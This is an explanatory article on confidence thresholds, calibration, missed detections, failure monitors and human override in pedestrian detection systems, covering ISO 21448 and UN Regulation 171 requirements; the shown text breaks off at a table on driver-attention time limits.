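# Low-confidence warnings and human override in pedestrian detection and other safety-critical perception systems

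## What a confidence score, a warning and an override are

Pedestrian detection software finds people in the output of a camera or other sensor. Cars use it to brake before a collision, some city buses use it to alert the driver to a person beside the vehicle, and industrial machines use it to stop when someone comes too close. Most detectors today are neural networks, which are programs trained on large numbers of labelled examples. A detector can fail to report a person, which is called a miss, or report a person who isn't there, which is called a false detection. Because of these mistakes, manufacturers often keep a human involved. When the software's own measurements indicate poor perception, it gives a low-confidence warning, and the human can override the system, meaning that the human's input takes priority over what the system is doing.

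How much the human must do depends on the kind of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that regulators also cite, mainly distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving. With driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct the car throughout. With automated driving, the car performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as motorways in fair weather, and no one has to supervise it.

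### From a camera frame to a decision

A car's camera delivers perhaps ten to thirty frames a second. For each frame, the network outputs candidate boxes, which are rectangles drawn around parts of the image, each with a category ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an overview from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes the score as a measure of how likely it is that the category is correct. How well the score measures this depends on its calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

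The network tends to propose several overlapping boxes for the same person, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes those that largely overlap it. The software then drops any remaining box whose score is below a confidence threshold.

A tracker links boxes across frames, which gives stronger evidence than a single frame. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), a method for drone footage, a confident detection that matches no existing track starts a tentative one. The tracker confirms the tentative track only after several consecutive matches and deletes it at the first failed match, which removes detections that appear in only one frame. Many trackers also use two score thresholds. *GRACE* (2026), which follows pedestrians through several cameras, requires a score of 0.5 to start a track but accepts scores down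 to 0.3 to continue one, because a person already in view is likely to still be there.

As an invented example, suppose a detector misses a given person in 20% of frames and reports a person at some empty spot in 10% of frames, and the tracker requires three hits in five frames. If the errors in each frame were independent, the tracker would miss the person about 6% of the time and accept the false detection less than 1% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because a person hidden behind a parked van is still hidden a tenth of a second later, and a poster of a woman looks like a woman in every frame. Confirmation also adds delay. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

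For each confirmed track, the software estimates whether and how soon the person's path will cross the vehicle's. It then brakes, warns, or does nothing. Designers usually require stronger evidence for hard braking than for a warning, because a needless emergency stop can cause a crash.

### Where to put the threshold

Suppose one frame yields the following ten candidates, all invented.

| Score | What is really there | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
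|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | Adult crossing in full view | kept | kept |
| 0.88 | Adult waiting at the kerb | kept | kept |
| 0.71 | Child beside the adult | kept | kept |
| 0.63 | Life-size figure on a poster | kept | kept |
| 0.46 | Person seen from the side, pushing a bicycle | dropped | kept |
| 0.38 | Litter bin | dropped | kept |
| 0.31 | Person with legs behind a parked car | dropped | kept |
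| 0.27 | Shadow of a tree | dropped | kept |
| 0.22 | Folded parasol outside a café | dropped | kept |
| 0.12 | Person in dark clothes beyond the headlights | dropped | dropped |

There are six people in the scene. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds three of them, misses three, and reports one poster as a person. At 0.2 it finds five and misses one, but it reports four things that aren't people. Lowering the threshold therefore removes two misses and adds three false detections. Any false detection that survives tracking and seems to lie in the vehicle's path can become a false alarm, which is a warning or a braking action when there is no danger. No threshold separates the people in this list from the false detections, because the poster scores higher than three of the people. Real detectors have the same problem. *ByteTraX* (2026), a paper on tracking, notes that the scores of true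 and false detections overlap substantially in all but the most closely fitted models.

Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much worse a miss is than a false detection. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) expresses this as λ, the number of false detections a designer will accept to avoid one miss. If *p* is the true probability that a box contains a real object, the expected penalty is 1 − *p* for keeping the box and λ*p* for dropping it. The penalty for keeping it is smaller or equal when *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.5 if a miss is as bad as a false detection (λ = 1), and 0.2 if it is four times as bad (λ = 4). Even λ = 4 looks low for a pedestrian in front of a car. The rule needs a true probability, however, and a raw score may not be one.

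The choice of threshold can greatly change how many pedestrians a detector misses. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images of about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.2% of the people with no threshold, 5.6% at 0.25, 8.1% at 0.5 and 10.8% at 0.75. ALFNet missed 7.2%, 34.1%, 43.9% and 60.6% at the same settings. The low miss rates come with false detections, which these figures don't include. Still, a score of 0.5 means different things in different detectors. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, found large differences even between training runs of the same design, and concluded that engineers have to set the threshold separately for each trained detector.

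A confidence threshold that works during the day may fail at night. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear-weather images so that a standard detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold enough to get back to 20% produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far too many for the detections to be useful to a driver.

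Changing the threshold cannot prevent some misses, because the network never proposes a box for the person. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors and looked at the 348 pedestrians who mattered most, those in clear view within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated for an automatic stop from 30 km/h. Even with the threshold at 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors missed one of these people. That rate is small, but a person missed this way has no low score that could trigger a warning. As Taylor and colleagues put it, a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

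### Doubt about an object and doubt about the sensor

In software, "doubt" is shorthand for a measurement that designers treat as a reason for caution, not a feeling of uncertainty. Designers can take two quite different measurements of this kind.

Doubt about an object concerns a single bounding box. With a score of 0.31, the object behind the parked car may or may not be a person, and this usually becomes clear within a second or two as the vehicle gets closer. A useful response is limited to that object, such as slowing down a little or directing the driver's eyes to it.

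A degradation warning signals doubt about the sensor, which affects everything in view. Low sun, fog, dirt on the lens or a knocked camera can degrade every detection for minutes at a time, and the proper response may be to drive more slowly from then on or return control to a human. The warning needs its own source of evidence because the object scores may not reveal the problem. The detector may find no candidates in an image taken in thick fog, so the later stages receive the same input as they would from an empty road.

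Fraunhofer therefore recommends separate modules beside the detector, including a monitor that checks whether inputs and outputs are plausible, and a test for data that the network cannot process. Building them is difficult. Taylor and colleagues tried to switch thresholds automatically by estimating the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog.

### Four jobs for the human

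SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), describes six levels, from 0 to 5, largely by what the human still has to do. It excludes warnings to a person who is driving. It also excludes automatic emergency braking, because a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's role. The human's job is simplest in these cases, since a bus driver who hears a beep is driving the whole time. Overriding a warning means judging it wrong and carrying on. Where the vehicle also brakes by itself, overriding means cancelling the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator firmly.

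Supervising is the job that goes with driver assistance, which is Level 2 when the car both steers and controls its speed. The driver has to notice mistakes whether or not any warning comes. Override is therefore a constant possibility, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for such systems, defines it as any driver action that temporarily intervenes through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. The details differ by control:

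- Braking harder than the system does ends its control of speed, which does not resume until the driver takes a separate action.
- Pressing the accelerator suspends the system's control of speed, and the system picks it up again afterwards.
- Turning the wheel overrides the steering, and the effort needed must not exceed 50 newtons, about the force that holds up a 5-kilogram weight.

Supervision is also becoming less hands-on. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed rules that let cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The rules also let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but the driver remains responsible.

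At Level 3, the lowest level of automated driving, the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal to resume control. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring it. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If nobody responds, some cars stop by themselves, which is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. Override here means that the person can take the wheel at any time, even without a request, and the system must disengage immediately. Few people use Level 3 systems so far. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series and expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same in two models. The reasons include high cost and weak demand.

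The remote assistant works with Level 4 driverless cars and may be in another city. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed. This is an override only in a loose sense, because the assistant overrules the car's classification of the object while the car still does all the steering and braking. A remote driver can overrule the car's steering and speed directly, and SAE's standard treats that as a separate role. Passengers have less power than either. They can ask the car to stop driving itself, but a Level 4 system may wait until it is safe to comply. Remote assistance is now an ordinary enough job that an industry consortium, AVSC (2026), published a best practice in August on how to train, assess and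 requalify remote assistants.

### Why pair a person with a detector

The case for all four jobs rests on the idea that people and detectors fail in different situations. A detector does not get tired and can cover several directions at once. People rarely mistake a poster for a pedestrian, and they can recognise someone from a foot under a parked van. The detectors Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested did worse on people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side, and much worse when something hid the lower body. People crossing the road in front of a car usually appear from the side, and few drivers would find that view difficult.

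Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians and a driver overlooks 5%. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person 0.4% of the time. If the detector also missed every person the driver overlooked, the figure would be 5%, and the detector would have added nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere between, and there are two reasons to expect them closer to the second case than designers would like. Darkness and fog hamper eyes as well as cameras. The driver's attention also depends on the machine. The introduction to the UN regulation warns that the better a system is, the more likely its driver is to trust it and supervise it less. In October 2025 a Changan car in assisted mode on a Chinese expressway failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the collision killed a family of three. City News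 Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes.

A warning is meant to bring that attention back at the right moment, which requires three things. The system has to register that its perception is doubtful, which it cannot do if the detector never drew a box around the pedestrian. The human has to heed the warning, which becomes less likely when real danger is rare and most alerts are false. And the human needs enough time to act. Feifel and colleagues' figure of 22 metres at 30 km/h included 0.4 seconds for the computer to process the image. Adding 1.5 seconds for a driver to react to a warning raises it to 34 metres. Drivers who have stopped watching the road need longer to react.

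These conditions conflict. A lower threshold catches more doubtful cases, and catches them earlier, but also causes more false alarms, which lead the driver to take warnings less seriously. Waiting for extra frames reduces false alarms, but the car keeps moving in the meantime, so the driver has less time to react.

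## Whether a detector's confidence reveals its mistakes

A detector gives every box it reports a confidence score, so the score is the obvious place to look for signs of poor perception. Engineers have good methods for correcting inaccurate scores but much weaker ones for finding people the detector missed and so never scored.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an engineer runs the detector on images in which people have already marked every object. A reported box typically counts as right if it matches a marked object of the same category closely enough, for example if their shared area is at least half of their combined area. The engineer then sorts the boxes into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that were right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number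 of boxes in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here n is the number of boxes, nₖ is the number in bin k, accₖ is the share of boxes in that bin that were correct, and confₖ is their average score. The following figures for 200 boxes are invented.

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
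| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The weighted gaps add up to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.085. This detector is overconfident about its high-scoring boxes and slightly underconfident about its low-scoring ones, which a threshold of 0.5 would discard.

The result also depends on how the engineer averages. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, finds that averaging over all boxes gives a different error from averaging over images. Pooling all the boxes gives crowded images more weight, so a detector could have a low ECE on busy shopping streets and still give misleading scores for a lone pedestrian on a country road.

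The formula also leaves out people the detector missed. In the example, 130 of the 200 boxes were right, and the ECE is 0.085 whether the images contained 130 people or 500.

### Scores at night and in fog

That omission matters for recent results on bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images to find cars, buses, trucks and people, then tested them without further training on 3,134 images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. The ECE of the YOLO detectors, a widely used family of fast networks, stayed at 0.03 or less. But detection accuracy, on a standard measure that combines misses and false detections, fell by up to 62.9% at night.

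A detector can have trustworthy confidence scores and still miss much of what it should detect. This is probably because the boxes it still reports in the dark are mostly easy ones, whose scores remain reliable. An engineer who looked only at the expected calibration error (ECE) would therefore underestimate how much darkness harms detection.

The fifth detector, DETR, had an ECE of 0.579, which makes its scores useless as a warning signal. Training may explain part of this error, because Mahin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every detector, and it may have suited DETR badly. Their "person" category combines children and adults, so YOLO's low ECE is not evidence that its scores are well calibrated for children, who are shorter and fill fewer pixels. The evidence for fog is also limited, because the foggy images contain only 238 people.

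### Correcting the scores

If scores are consistently too high or too low, engineers can correct them without retraining the detector. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output by a fixed number before converting it into a score. With a divisor of 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a divisor, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls.

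These methods adjust only the scores of boxes the detector has already produced. Taylor and colleagues review an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues (2024) in which isotonic regression nearly halved a detector's calibration error in artificial fog, but the fog still made the box positions less accurate. Rescaling also never moves a low-scoring box above a higher-scoring one, so the poster in the earlier list of candidates would still rank above real people.

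Taylor and colleagues try to get around this by estimating each box's probability from 68 measurements, including its size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes, and the scores of competing categories. This can change the ranking, since a box scored 0.4 may be more likely to be correct with one shape and position than with another. But the method still starts from the detector's proposed boxes.

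### Certainty is a poor guide to danger

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score measures only how likely the label is to be correct, not how dangerous the object is. In one robot experiment, confidence and danger were only weakly related.

In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) used a four-legged robot with a camera to guide a robot car that had none. A vision-language model labelled the objects in view and attached a confidence to each. Over 65 seconds of recordings in an office, a corridor and a stairwell, the system processed 973 detections. People had the highest average confidence, 0.870, and stood closest to the robot, at 0.91 metres on average. Cabinets were about as close, at 1.00 metre, but their average confidence was only 0.613.

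The researchers then compared the lowest confidence in each processing cycle with the risk score their system gave that cycle. The correlation was 0.301, so confidence accounted for about 9% of the variation in risk. Distance to the nearest obstacle had a correlation of −0.607 with risk and accounted for about 37% of the variation. Higher confidence went with slightly higher risk because the model gave its highest confidence scores to the people right in front of it. A robot that widened its safety margin only when confidence fell would therefore give the smallest margin to a person less than a metre away.

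The study is small, its risk score comes from the researchers' own software, and its consecutive video frames are nearly identical. A vision-language model's confidence may also behave differently from a car detector's score. Despite these limits, a system still needs to warn about a clearly recognised pedestrian on a collision course, and a low-confidence warning will not do that.

Dwedar and colleagues also had 89 detections with no usable score. They kept these and treated them as maximally uncertain, since deleting them would have removed real obstacles from the robot's map. The stairwell recordings were a harder case, because a staircase going down is dangerous but has no object to put a box around. The check for collisions with obstacles passed in all 361 cycles. The robot stayed put because a separate rule required its whole path to lie on floor that the system had positively identified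 as safe.

### The silent miss

Many pedestrian detection systems treat a stretch of road as clear unless a box marks something in it. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for laser-based detectors, calls the resulting misses "silent". No method of rescaling confidence scores can help with these misses, because they have no confidence to calibrate, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out.

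A driver needs a probability that the space ahead is empty, and ordinary detectors don't output one. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports an attempt to derive it from the detectors' usual scores. For regions of one fixed size, the calibration error was 0.9915, close to the worst possible. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.5435 and Platt scaling to 0.0023, but the error returned to roughly its original level when the researchers tested regions of a different size. The space a car needs to be clear varies with its speed and path, so a correction that works for only one size is of little use.

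If a detector doesn't estimate the probability that an area is empty, the simplest defence is to lower its confidence threshold until it misses as few people as possible. To turn this into a rule, Feifel and colleagues calculated the share of nearby, clearly visible pedestrians that each detector missed at every threshold. This share falls as the threshold is lowered, until it reaches a minimum. The highest threshold that reaches this minimum is the upper bound for safe use, because a higher one would miss more of these pedestrians. Lowering the threshold further adds false detections without finding any more of these pedestrians.

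To measure the drawback of operating at the bound, they counted ghost detections, which are false boxes nowhere near a person. Of the 44 detectors, the one with the fewest ghosts still produced 0.48 per image at its bound. At ten frames a second, that is almost five ghosts a second before the tracker removes the short-lived ones. That detector's design had the worst average score on the standard pedestrian benchmark, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark would probably have passed it over. The same design also accounted for four of the seven detectors that still missed a nearby pedestrian at a threshold of 0.01.

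The rule ensures that a detector with a floor of zero finds every nearby pedestrian in that set of images, but it does not guarantee the same result on other streets.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods for making promises about new data. It uses a set of labelled examples to choose a setting that keeps the average error on new examples below a limit, whatever the network's internal workings. Taylor and colleagues apply a version of it, conformal risk control, to the confidence threshold:

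1. Choose a miss budget α, for example 0.2, meaning that the detector may miss 20% of the objects in an image on average.
2. Run the detector on n labelled images and calculate R, the average share of objects missed per image, for every possible threshold.
3. Take the highest threshold for which n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) is no more than α.

The added term provides a safety margin because there are only n examples. With 99 images and a budget of 20%, R may be at most 19.2%. With four images, R would have to be zero, and with three, no threshold would qualify.

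Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each condition in photographs of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand. The miss rate stayed between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the miss rate in fog rose to 25.1%.

The guarantee assumes that new images are like random draws from the same pool as the labelled ones. Driving breaks this assumption, because a car that enters a fog bank records hundreds of foggy frames in a row. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather help only if the car can identify the weather. The budget is also an average, so a detector can meet it by finding everyone in easy images and missing most of the people in hard ones.

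Missing boxes are a problem here too. Taylor and colleagues describe a railway-signal study by Andéol and colleagues (2023), who enlarged the detector's boxes until they covered enough of the signals. This did not work on images where the detector had drawn no box, and two of the three detectors could not meet the error limit.

False detections don't count against the guarantee. In an example from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a detector labels the moon as a kite without penalty. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the human labels. In another of the paper's images, labellers had marked a statue as a person, so when the detector correctly did not report a person there, it counted as a miss.

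Conformal prediction limits how many people the system misses on average, which is useful to a manufacturer choosing a threshold or writing a safety argument. It is much less useful to a driver because it does not identify when the system is missing someone.

### Asking several detectors

A system can get evidence at the moment of failure by running several detectors on the same image and measuring how much they disagree. If one finds a pedestrian and another doesn't, that is a reason for caution. For this to work, a detector that reports nothing has to count as a score of zero, a convention that *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) also uses. Suppose three detectors give a person scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two miss the person entirely and so count as 0. The average is 0.48 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is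 about 0.40, which is a strong sign of doubt.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, tested this idea on stop signs in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026). They chose stop signs because it is easy to calculate how early a car must detect one. At 30 mph on a dry road, a car needs about 25.5 metres to stop comfortably, so they required the average score of five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car came within that distance. They ran 972 simulated approaches with different cloud, rain, fog, sunlight and objects in front of the sign, and then 1,056 harsher ones. Many of the approaches went well. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions.

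In one simulated approach in clear weather, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The detectors' average confidence was almost zero at 25.5 metres and passed 0.75 only at about 13.5 metres. Between those distances, the detectors disagreed widely. Their disagreement was a real warning, but it came when the car was already too close to stop.

The researchers also drove a real car towards a sign with a person standing in front of it. At 10 mph, the average rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 10 metres, when it fell from 0.85 to 0.15. The spread jumped at the same moment, so a warning based on disagreement would have worked there. The average recovered at about 7 metres, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres.

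At 25 mph the stopping distance was 19 metres. From 39 metres down to that point, all five detectors gave the sign a score of about zero, with very little spread between them. Their average score passed 0.75 just before 13 metres, about half a second too late to stop at that speed.

Vassilev and colleagues treat a low average score with a low spread across the five detectors as evidence of a systemic failure. This works for researchers who know that a stop sign is present. On a road without one, the same detectors would also agree on a score of zero, so a car that used this pattern as a warning would raise it almost everywhere. The detectors were also similar, since all five were trained on the same collection of images, and three were variants of DETR and two were versions of YOLO. More varied detectors would probably disagree more often, but disagreement can reveal a miss only if at least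 one of them finds the object.

Two real approaches to one sign show that such agreement happens outside simulation, in a situation as ordinary as a person standing in front of a sign, but they cannot show how often it happens.

### Fourteen missed frames

A tracker gives the software another chance to register a miss, because it stores the detector's recent detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) works through an example in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A car approaches a stopped car, which its detector finds and then loses. The tracker keeps the object through eight missed frames in a row and drops it after the ninth. The automation then has no obstacle to brake for, and the researchers calculate that five more misses lead to a crash.

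The safety case elsewhere assumes ten frames a second and a speed of 40 km/h. Under those assumptions, nine frames last 0.9 seconds, in which the car travels 10 metres, and all fourteen last 1.4 seconds, or almost 16 metres.

If the tracker still predicts the car after the detector stops reporting it, the mismatch is direct evidence of a problem, and a designer could use it to trigger a warning. A warning issued only when the tracker drops the car would leave the driver half a second. A warning at the first missed frame would leave 1.3 seconds, still less than the 1.5 seconds allowed earlier for a driver to react, and it would go off very often because isolated misses are common. If the detector misses the stopped car from the beginning, the tracker has nothing to predict, so there is no mismatch.

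Salvi and colleagues put the rate of relevant misses at about 23% of frames. At that rate, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be around one in a billion if frames were independent, and 23% if a car missed in the first frame were also missed in the rest. The true probability lies between these figures and depends almost entirely on how long the cause of a miss lasts.

The safety case avoids the question by assuming that every miss causes a crash and that there is a stopped car every 500 metres. This gives a crash rate of about 0.0005 per frame, or roughly one collision every 2 kilometres if taken literally. That figure is only an upper bound, and to reduce it to an acceptable level a manufacturer would need evidence on sequences of misses. Miss rates for single images, which most of the experiments described here measure, cannot provide that evidence.

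### Monitors for the camera and the detector

The remaining option is a separate program that predicts when the detector is likely to fail. One kind checks the image for signs of a blinded or degraded camera, such as blur, low contrast or darkness. Tesla's warnings about poor visibility serve the same purpose. Another kind monitors the activity inside the detector's network.

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor of the first kind. It used the weather, the type of road, the time of day, and measurements of brightness, clarity, contrast and blur to learn rules for when a standard YOLO detector could be relied on. For example, it excluded clear nights on city streets with very low brightness and contrast. Because the rules are readable, an engineer can check them and write them into the description of where the car may drive itself.

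The monitor did badly as an alarm. The researchers compared it with several alternatives, including one that raised alarms at random. They recorded how often each monitor flagged a frame with a missed object, how often it failed to flag one, and how often it raised a false alarm.

| Monitor | Misses caught (% of frames) | Misses let through (% of frames) | Needless alarms (% of frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
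| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Readable rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |

The decision tree, a standard method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well as chance. The readable rules raised few needless alarms, mainly because they raised few alarms at all. They caught none of the misses that would have led to a collision with a stopped car. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of those misses, but it also raised needless alarms on 77% of all frames.

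These results come from one detector and one set of images, and the researchers had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was least reliable, so the monitors had fewer errors to detect. The pattern still makes sense, because brightness and blur describe the whole image. They can reveal that a camera is dirty, dazzled or in the dark, but not that the detector has missed a pedestrian in a sharp, well-lit image because of her pose or because a van hides her legs.

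Monitors that read the detector's internal activity are more likely to catch such cases, and their designers now train them directly on misses. *LFA* (2026) counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses even one object, because an average accuracy for the frame can hide a single missed person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) trains its monitor specifically on missed people. It also uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, because earlier monitors relied only on signals from the detector they were checking. *TRIM* tracks the internal activity over several frames. On a public driving dataset, its monitor separated failures from normal operation better than an otherwise identical one that used a single frame.

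These monitors can raise an alarm for a pedestrian who has no box and no score, which a method based on confidence alone cannot do. But the alarm is a learned prediction, so it is subject to the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. *LFA* also makes its prediction for the whole frame, so a warning based on it could prompt a driver to look up but not show them where to look.

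## What safety standards require when a perception system reaches its limits

Because no monitor yet catches every missed pedestrian, a manufacturer can't show that its detector will find everyone on every road. Regulators could keep such systems off the road, but for driver assistance they have instead approved them on condition that a person makes up for the gaps. In the introduction to UN Regulation 171, UNECE explains that these systems can't handle every situation, so it expects the driver to be in control at all times. It also accepts that perhaps no system can obey every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver to compensate.

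Car manufacturers have to make a perception system detect its limits where it can, tell the human, and let the human override it. Safety standards for cars mostly don't set a confidence score below which the system must warn its user or hand over, although people often claim they do. Manufacturers choose the score themselves. A draft standard for sensors around machinery comes closer to setting a threshold, because it sets minimum probabilities.

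Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the same confidence threshold can give very different miss rates in different detectors. This is a good reason not to set a threshold in law, since a single threshold for everyone would in effect require a different level of safety from each car.

### Hazards without a fault

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long had a standard for faults in cars, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor circuit or a software error. But a camera that works perfectly can still fail to show a person in fog. ISO addressed such cases in a separate document, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), known as ISO 21448. It applies when a system without faults is dangerous because its software misunderstands the scene or because the system copes badly with changes in the weather or sensor input.

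The method begins with a description of what the system should do and the harm it could cause. Engineers then look for triggers, which are conditions that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. If a detector is weak in high-contrast light, for example, a low sun behind a pedestrian is a trigger. The method divides situations by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers deal with known hazardous situations through redesign and targeted tests, and look for unknown ones through long test drives and simulation.

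When the remaining risk is too high, the manufacturer's main options are to improve the system, restrict what it does, or hand authority over to the driver. If a snowstorm blinds the sensors, for example, the manufacturer could heat the sensor covers or add a radar. It could instead lower the system's top speed or make the system unavailable in heavy snow. Or it could have the car warn the driver and hand back the steering and braking. Handing over control is usually the cheapest option, but it works only if the driver is ready and can see better than the sensors, which is doubtful in a snowstorm.

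ISO replaced the 2019 edition with a full international standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The current edition still has a clause on handing over authority, alongside others on system modification and functional restrictions. The 2019 text mainly addressed emergency systems and driver assistance, while the current one covers automation levels 1 to 5, as well as remote assistance where it can create a hazard.

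Both editions cover foreseeable misuse, and the 2019 introduction gives a lack of attention during Level 2 driving as an example. A manufacturer that relies on the driver to take over therefore has to consider drivers who are looking at their phones. Only deliberate abuse, such as tampering with the system, is outside the scope.

The numbers in the standard describe outcomes. The manufacturer specifies how much risk may remain and must show that the car meets that target. For example, an annex to the 2019 edition works through an acceptable rate of false alarms for automatic emergency braking. Engineers can adjust the confidence threshold, among many other settings, to meet such a target.

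### Approaching and crossing a boundary

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN Regulation 171 has more force, because a manufacturer needs approval under it to sell a driver assistance system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, 61 parties to the UN agreement apply the regulation.

In the regulation, UNECE uses "shall" for duties that a system must always meet. It uses "shall aim to" for duties that the system may sometimes fail to meet, for instance because of outside disturbances, and "shall be designed to" for duties that an assessor can check better by studying the design than by testing the car. Override is in the strictest category, "shall". Paragraph 5.1.4 requires a means to override or switch off the system safely at any time, whatever the system has or hasn't detected.

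Paragraph 5.3.5 deals with system boundaries, the conditions beyond which the system isn't designed to help. The manufacturer draws them up itself, with guidance from a list that includes fog, rain, light, road works and the presence of pedestrians. The duties depend on what the system can detect:

- If the system identifies that the car is approaching a boundary, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time".
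- If it identifies that the car has crossed one, it must go into stand-by, notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a way the driver can control.
- If it cannot detect a boundary at all, the manufacturer must document this and convince the approval authority that the car is still safe.

The duty to notify is strict, but it starts only when the system has identified the boundary, which it need only "aim to" do. A car that drives into thin fog without detecting it has therefore not broken the notification rule. The duty to justify undetectable boundaries partly closes this gap, since an authority can refuse approval if the explanation is poor. But the regulation sets no standard for a sufficient justification, so how well this works depends on how strictly the authority judges the explanation.

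The rule is stricter for a dirty or misaligned sensor. UNECE treats sensor blockage as a failure, and the system must be able to detect failures that affect its safe operation. It must therefore be able to detect snow stuck to a camera, but it only has to aim to detect snow in the air. This roughly matches what the technology can do, since an image monitor has a fair chance of detecting a blocked lens.

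The manufacturer also has to prevent a system near a boundary from switching on and off repeatedly, for example in patchy fog. One way is to use two thresholds, as many trackers do. The system might stop helping when visibility falls below 80 metres and become available again only above 120 metres. If the system is at a boundary and the car starts to drift over a lane marking while the driver isn't steering, the system has to keep helping to steer as far as it can, and warn the driver with a light and either a sound or a vibration.

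### What a manufacturer has to declare about pedestrians

Under the regulation, the manufacturer declares the highest speed at which the car can avoid a pedestrian standing in its lane, and one crossing its path, without help from the driver. UNECE accepts the declaration if the system succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests.

The approval authority then runs each basic test at least twice and repeats it once if one of the runs fails. The car passes if it succeeds twice. If runs were independent, a car that avoided the dummy pedestrian only 70% of the time would pass the test about 78% of the time. The authority may demand more runs, and the manufacturer must still document the 90%. The track test is therefore best understood as a spot check on the manufacturer's own evidence.

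The declaration also lists road events, including pedestrian crossings. For each, the manufacturer indicates whether the system will respond on detecting it, give an early warning, or be unable to respond. Because the last answer is allowed, a driver assistance system may be legal on roads with pedestrian crossings that it can't respond to, provided the manufacturer says so and satisfies the authority that the driver can cope. The manufacturer has to publish the system's limits in language a layperson can follow, so the driver learns about them from the manual, a video or a website. The drafters concede that no rule can guarantee that anyone reads this information.

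### Seconds for the driver

The regulation sets much more exact requirements for the driver's attention than for the car's perception. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. Above 10 km/h, a driver who keeps looking away triggers a sequence of steps with fixed time limits. These are the latest times the original version allows, with the distance the car would cover at a constant 100 km/h.

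| Time since looking away | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
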